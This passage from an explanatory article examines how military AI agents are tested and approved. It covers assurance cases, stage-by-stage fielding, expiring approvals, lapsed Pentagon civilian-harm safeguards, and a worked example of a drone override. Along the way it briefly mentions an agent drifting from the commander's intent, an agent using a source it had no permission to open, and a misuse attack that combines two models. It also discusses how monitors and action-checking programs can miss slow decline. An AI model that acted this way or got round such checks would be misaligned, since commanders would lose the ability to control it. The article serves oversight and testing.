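An assurance case makes such assumptions explicit. It consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that bears on those claims, and an argument for why the evidence supports them. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents. A military can write sensible claims, run careful tests and satisfy every procedural requirement without anyone examining whether the tests resemble the battlefield.

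Evidence always comes from one version of a system, under certain conditions, on a sample of cases, using chosen measures. Anyone who bases an argument on that evidence has to justify all of these. The harbour team might have tested last month's software in calm weather with local boats, and measured how often the labels were right but not what crews did with them. The overconfident Air Force targeting system failed in this way.

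The official who approves a system usually works outside the test organisation and also has to consider military need, cost and schedule. A written argument lets that person see which assumptions they are accepting.

### Four groups of assumptions

The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it launched Agent Network. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues published their assessment of whether existing methods could support such promises. They took their 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They sorted the eight assumptions behind these practices into four groups:

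| Group | What testers assume | What weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance | The agent chooses its own sources and combines tools in new ways |
| Stability | Trials are repeatable, results stay valid until someone changes the system, and its goal stays fixed | The agent keeps memories and revises its priorities |
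| Composability | Parts that work separately will work predictably together | Agents delegate to one another in free text |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it | The agent changes, works quickly and delegates out of sight |

Invented vignettes show what can go wrong. In the one on specifiability, an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One shifts a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the main force's screening unit an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who groups cases by type could file both under "reassign a unit" and try only one. Trying one is enough for a simple program that handles every reassignment by the same rule, but here it could miss the move that leaves the main force exposed.

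In the stability vignette, an agent coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as events unfold. Suppose it moves surveillance drones from a port to a bridge. It may have responded sensibly to new intelligence, or it may have misread the commander's intent. The order looks the same in both cases, and lower headquarters then change their plans to fit it. Testers could rerun the scenario without the new intelligence. If the agent still moves the drones, the intelligence was not the reason. Testers could also ask the commander beforehand which changes would be acceptable. These checks would help, but there is no accepted standard for telling adaptation from drift.

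In an example of a composability failure, a planning agent delegates the planning of supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each returns a plan that is valid by itself, but the plans assume different timetables and positions. Fuel might arrive on Tuesday for aircraft that leave on Monday. Staff officers would often have caught this conflict while talking to one another, but here an agent does the coordinating.

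Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment on deliberate misuse, in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even when each component is safe on its own.

The weaknesses described in the study are inferences from how agents and test methods work, not experimental results, and classified programmes may have solved some of them. The study gives good reason to doubt a broad claim of safety, but it cannot establish that Agent Network or any other system will fail.

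### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

Long tasks are a problem even when each step is very reliable. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to produce a recommendation, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones were. The chance that all 20 are right is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent

Nearly one recommendation in five would contain an error. For the whole chain to be right 99 per cent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

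Not every error ruins the result, and later steps can correct earlier ones. If a check caught and fixed half the errors, the figure would rise to about 90 per cent. But testers may have measured the 99 per cent on clean inputs, whereas in service each step receives the previous step's output. If that lowers the success rate per step to 97 per cent, only about 54 per cent of the chains would be error-free. Even when testers run the whole task, they should inspect the steps, because an agent can reach an acceptable answer in a dangerous way, such as by using a source it had no permission to open.

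### The missing evidence on override and handover

The supervisability vignette describes an agent that reassigns units continuously. The number of proposals depends on the agent's speed rather than on how many officers can review them, so officers have the least time for each one when the battle is busiest. An approval rate of 99 per cent could mean that the agent has improved or that officers have stopped checking, so the command needs to record what officers reject and why.

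Supervisability covers override and handover, but Richard and colleagues did not assess it because doing so requires experiments with people and an agent whose level of performance is known. If an agent's accuracy varies between 70 and 95 per cent from week to week, an operator who accepts 90 per cent of its advice may trust it too much one week and too little the next.

Both reasons are sound, but neither fills what the authors call the largest gap in the subject. An official who approves an agent despite its weaknesses, because a human is expected to catch the errors, is relying on the assumption with the least evidence. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The team has to supply the missing evidence from its own trials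 with operators.

### Narrowing the claim

Realistic tests could support a claim that the harbour software is safe only if the claim is limited, for example to one harbour, up to three drones, named data sources, visibility above two kilometres and operators who have completed a particular course. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself.

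Richard and colleagues warn that this is harder in war, because an enemy will try to push the system outside its limits. The claim must therefore cover how the system or its operator will notice that visibility has fallen or a source has become unreliable, and what happens next.

A separate program can enforce some of the limits by checking each action before the agent carries it out, and blocking any order to an armed drone unless the commander has authorised it. The program cannot check whether the agent has understood the commander's intent.

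Whatever the tests leave uncertain needs to be the responsibility of a named person with the authority to restrict or withdraw the system. For example, if nobody knows how operators will behave under fire, the harbour commander might take that responsibility and keep the drones unarmed until there is better evidence.

### When the evidence expires

Approval should end on a set date, and sooner if something important changes:

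| Event | Harbour example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The supplier replaces the language model | The whole task, including wrong labels and stop commands |
| New data source | The display adds a coastguard feed | Conflicts between sources, and sources that share an origin |
| New ally | A partner's drones join the patrol | Handovers, recall and the partner's rules of engagement |
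| More work | One operator gets six drones instead of three | Response times and missed warnings |

In another vignette by Richard and colleagues, a country connects its system to a coalition's coordinating agent, bringing its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation. The list of connections that testers approved is immediately out of date. Nobody has reconsidered which country is accountable for what, although adding an ally can look like a purely technical change.

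An agent with memory can also change without any such event. An officer who takes over a watch may inherit the system's guesses from the previous shift mixed in with its observations. In that case, only a fixed date or continuous monitoring will prompt a new test. One proposed method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly give it the same inputs as the system in service. A growing difference between their answers would show that the system in service had changed, though not which answer was better. The frozen copy is useful because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline.

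There is no established formula for how long approval should last. Three months might suit an agent that learns from every patrol, and a year might suit a fixed route planner. The team also has to decide in advance what happens if approval expires during a battle. The system could fall back to a simpler mode that testers have already approved, such as one that requires consent before every action. A commander who needs the full system for another week could extend the approval once, in writing, and be accountable for doing so.

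### Staged fielding and monitoring

The team does not have to introduce the whole system at once. In the harbour it could proceed in four stages:

1. The software labels boats, but crews do not see the labels. The team compares them with the crews' own decisions.
2. One experienced crew uses the software with unarmed drones and approves every action.
3. Other crews join, including newly trained ones and those on night shifts.
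4. The software starts some routine actions by itself, and the operator can stop them.

The opening stage is safe and can expose many wrong labels, but it gives no information about overreliance because nobody relies on the software yet. That risk appears when crews begin to see the labels, and it may grow over several months. Each stage therefore needs criteria for going back to an earlier stage as well as for moving on.

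Monitoring is hard because an accepted error leaves no obvious trace. Suppose operators accept 1,000 labels in a month and correctly reject another 20. Auditors check 100 of the accepted labels and find three wrong, which suggests that about 30 of the 1,000 are wrong. Operators would then have caught 20 of 50 errors, or 40 per cent. But with only three errors in the sample, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 77 per cent, so a useful audit would have to be larger.

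Auditors also need to know when AI was involved. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) recounts that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI. Without a record of AI use, no one can calculate how often the technology contributes to a wrongful strike.

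### How the Pentagon's follow-up lapsed

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, investigate and learn from civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The plan was not specific to AI, but it would have provided much of what a military needs to monitor an AI targeting system, including a shared database of incidents, staff trained to assess them, and "red teams" to challenge the identification of targets.

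The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported in May that more than half of the objectives had been mostly complete by February 2025. The department had fully met none of them by the deadline. The committee in charge did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, and some entries still listed only "combatant commands". It relied on commands to report their own progress, and one official told the inspectors that this data was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the reports, but the inspectors could not access the tracking tool to confirm this.

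The committee stopped meeting after that December. In February 2025 officials proposed large cuts. The secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped. Specialists left or moved to other jobs. The Army ended funding for the database, which was due to enter use in October 2025, although user tests had found serious problems with it.

The inspectors also found that the Joint Staff had not standardised how confident commanders must be in intelligence before they can treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff answered that the plan required only common terminology. Without a common threshold, two commands could act differently on the same 90 per cent rating from an AI system.

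On the day the watchdog's findings came out, the commander of US forces in the Iran war said that the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The abandoned database could have helped corroborate such reports.

The under secretary for policy rejected the call for a compliance plan and maintained that the department was complying with the law, partly because its civilian-protection centre still had full-time staff. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Pentagon "remains committed" to its responsibilities for civilian harm. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that senior officers had advised the defence secretary to keep the programme, and that by August there was talk of restoring part of it.

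In this case the safeguards lapsed without a formal decision while the strikes continued. With an expiry date, the military instead loses permission to use the system if nobody renews the evidence.

### The cost of delay

More testing can lead to deaths if it keeps a better system out of use. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI could reduce the misidentification of targets and that some systems can detect civilians and pause an attack. Delay can also give an advantage to an enemy who decides faster. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, described the choice as "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors" (quoted in Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

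A common reply is that slower decisions are often better. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, accept that human involvement causes some delay but argue that it allows more accurate discernment. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, supports their argument. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026) that the demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the strike followed from an accumulation of smaller decisions. But the argument and the strike both concern minutes or days spent on a decision, and neither shows that months of testing before a system enters service justify the delay.

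A simple calculation is more useful for that. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes a month and 30 of them hit the wrong target. A new system has a 70 per cent chance of reducing this to 20, and a 30 per cent chance of raising it to 50 because of a fault nobody has found. Over a year, the expected results are:

| Choice | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---:|
| Keep the present methods | 360 |
| Field the system now and never check it | 348 |
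| Test for three months, then use whichever is better | 297 |
| Field it now and withdraw it after one month if it is worse | 282 |

Immediate fielding can produce the fewest wrongful strikes, as supporters of speed argue, but only if the force discovers a bad system within three and a half months. If discovery takes longer, testing first is better. A military that cannot corroborate reports of civilian deaths is unlikely to discover a bad system in that time, so cutting civilian-harm staff also weakens the case for fielding quickly.

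The calculation also assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. If the new system works as hoped but lets the force strike twice as often, the force will hit 40 wrong targets a month instead of 30. More strikes might shorten the war, but that would need separate evidence.

The harm caused by delaying a release depends on what the software does. A feature that can only pause a planned strike, like some of the checks added to Maven after Minab, should reach users sooner than one that proposes new targets, but a feature that could pause missile defence still needs the full set of tests.

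### A worked case for one override

Suppose the harbour team wants to let drones start following boats without asking, as long as the operator can call them back. Its assurance case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With up to three unarmed drones, an operator stops a mistaken pursuit before the drone is within 100 metres of the boat, at least 95 per cent of the time |
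| Evidence | 59 operators did one surprise trial each at the end of a night shift, and all stopped the drone in time |
| Argument | The trials used the same console, software and drones as the harbour, and operators from the units that will serve there |
| Remaining uncertainty | How operators will respond during a real attack; the harbour commander owns this |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the model, the radio or the number of drones changes |
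| Fallback | The drone asks for approval before every pursuit |

Fifty-nine independent trials without a failure are just enough to support the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. A reviewer then notices that the radio delay in the trials never exceeded two seconds. Harbour records show longer delays 4 per cent of the time. If every stop command failed during those delays, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.96 × 5 + 4 = 8.8 per cent, so the evidence does not support the claim as written. Enemy jamming could make the longer delays far more common.

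Repeating the same trial with more operators would not solve this. The team could limit the claim to delays of two seconds or less and program the drone to turn back on its own when the delay is longer. The team would then need a separate test, with a deliberately slowed radio link, to show that the drone turns back before it reaches the 100-metre limit. Until the drone passes that test, the harbour commander should keep it in the fallback mode.
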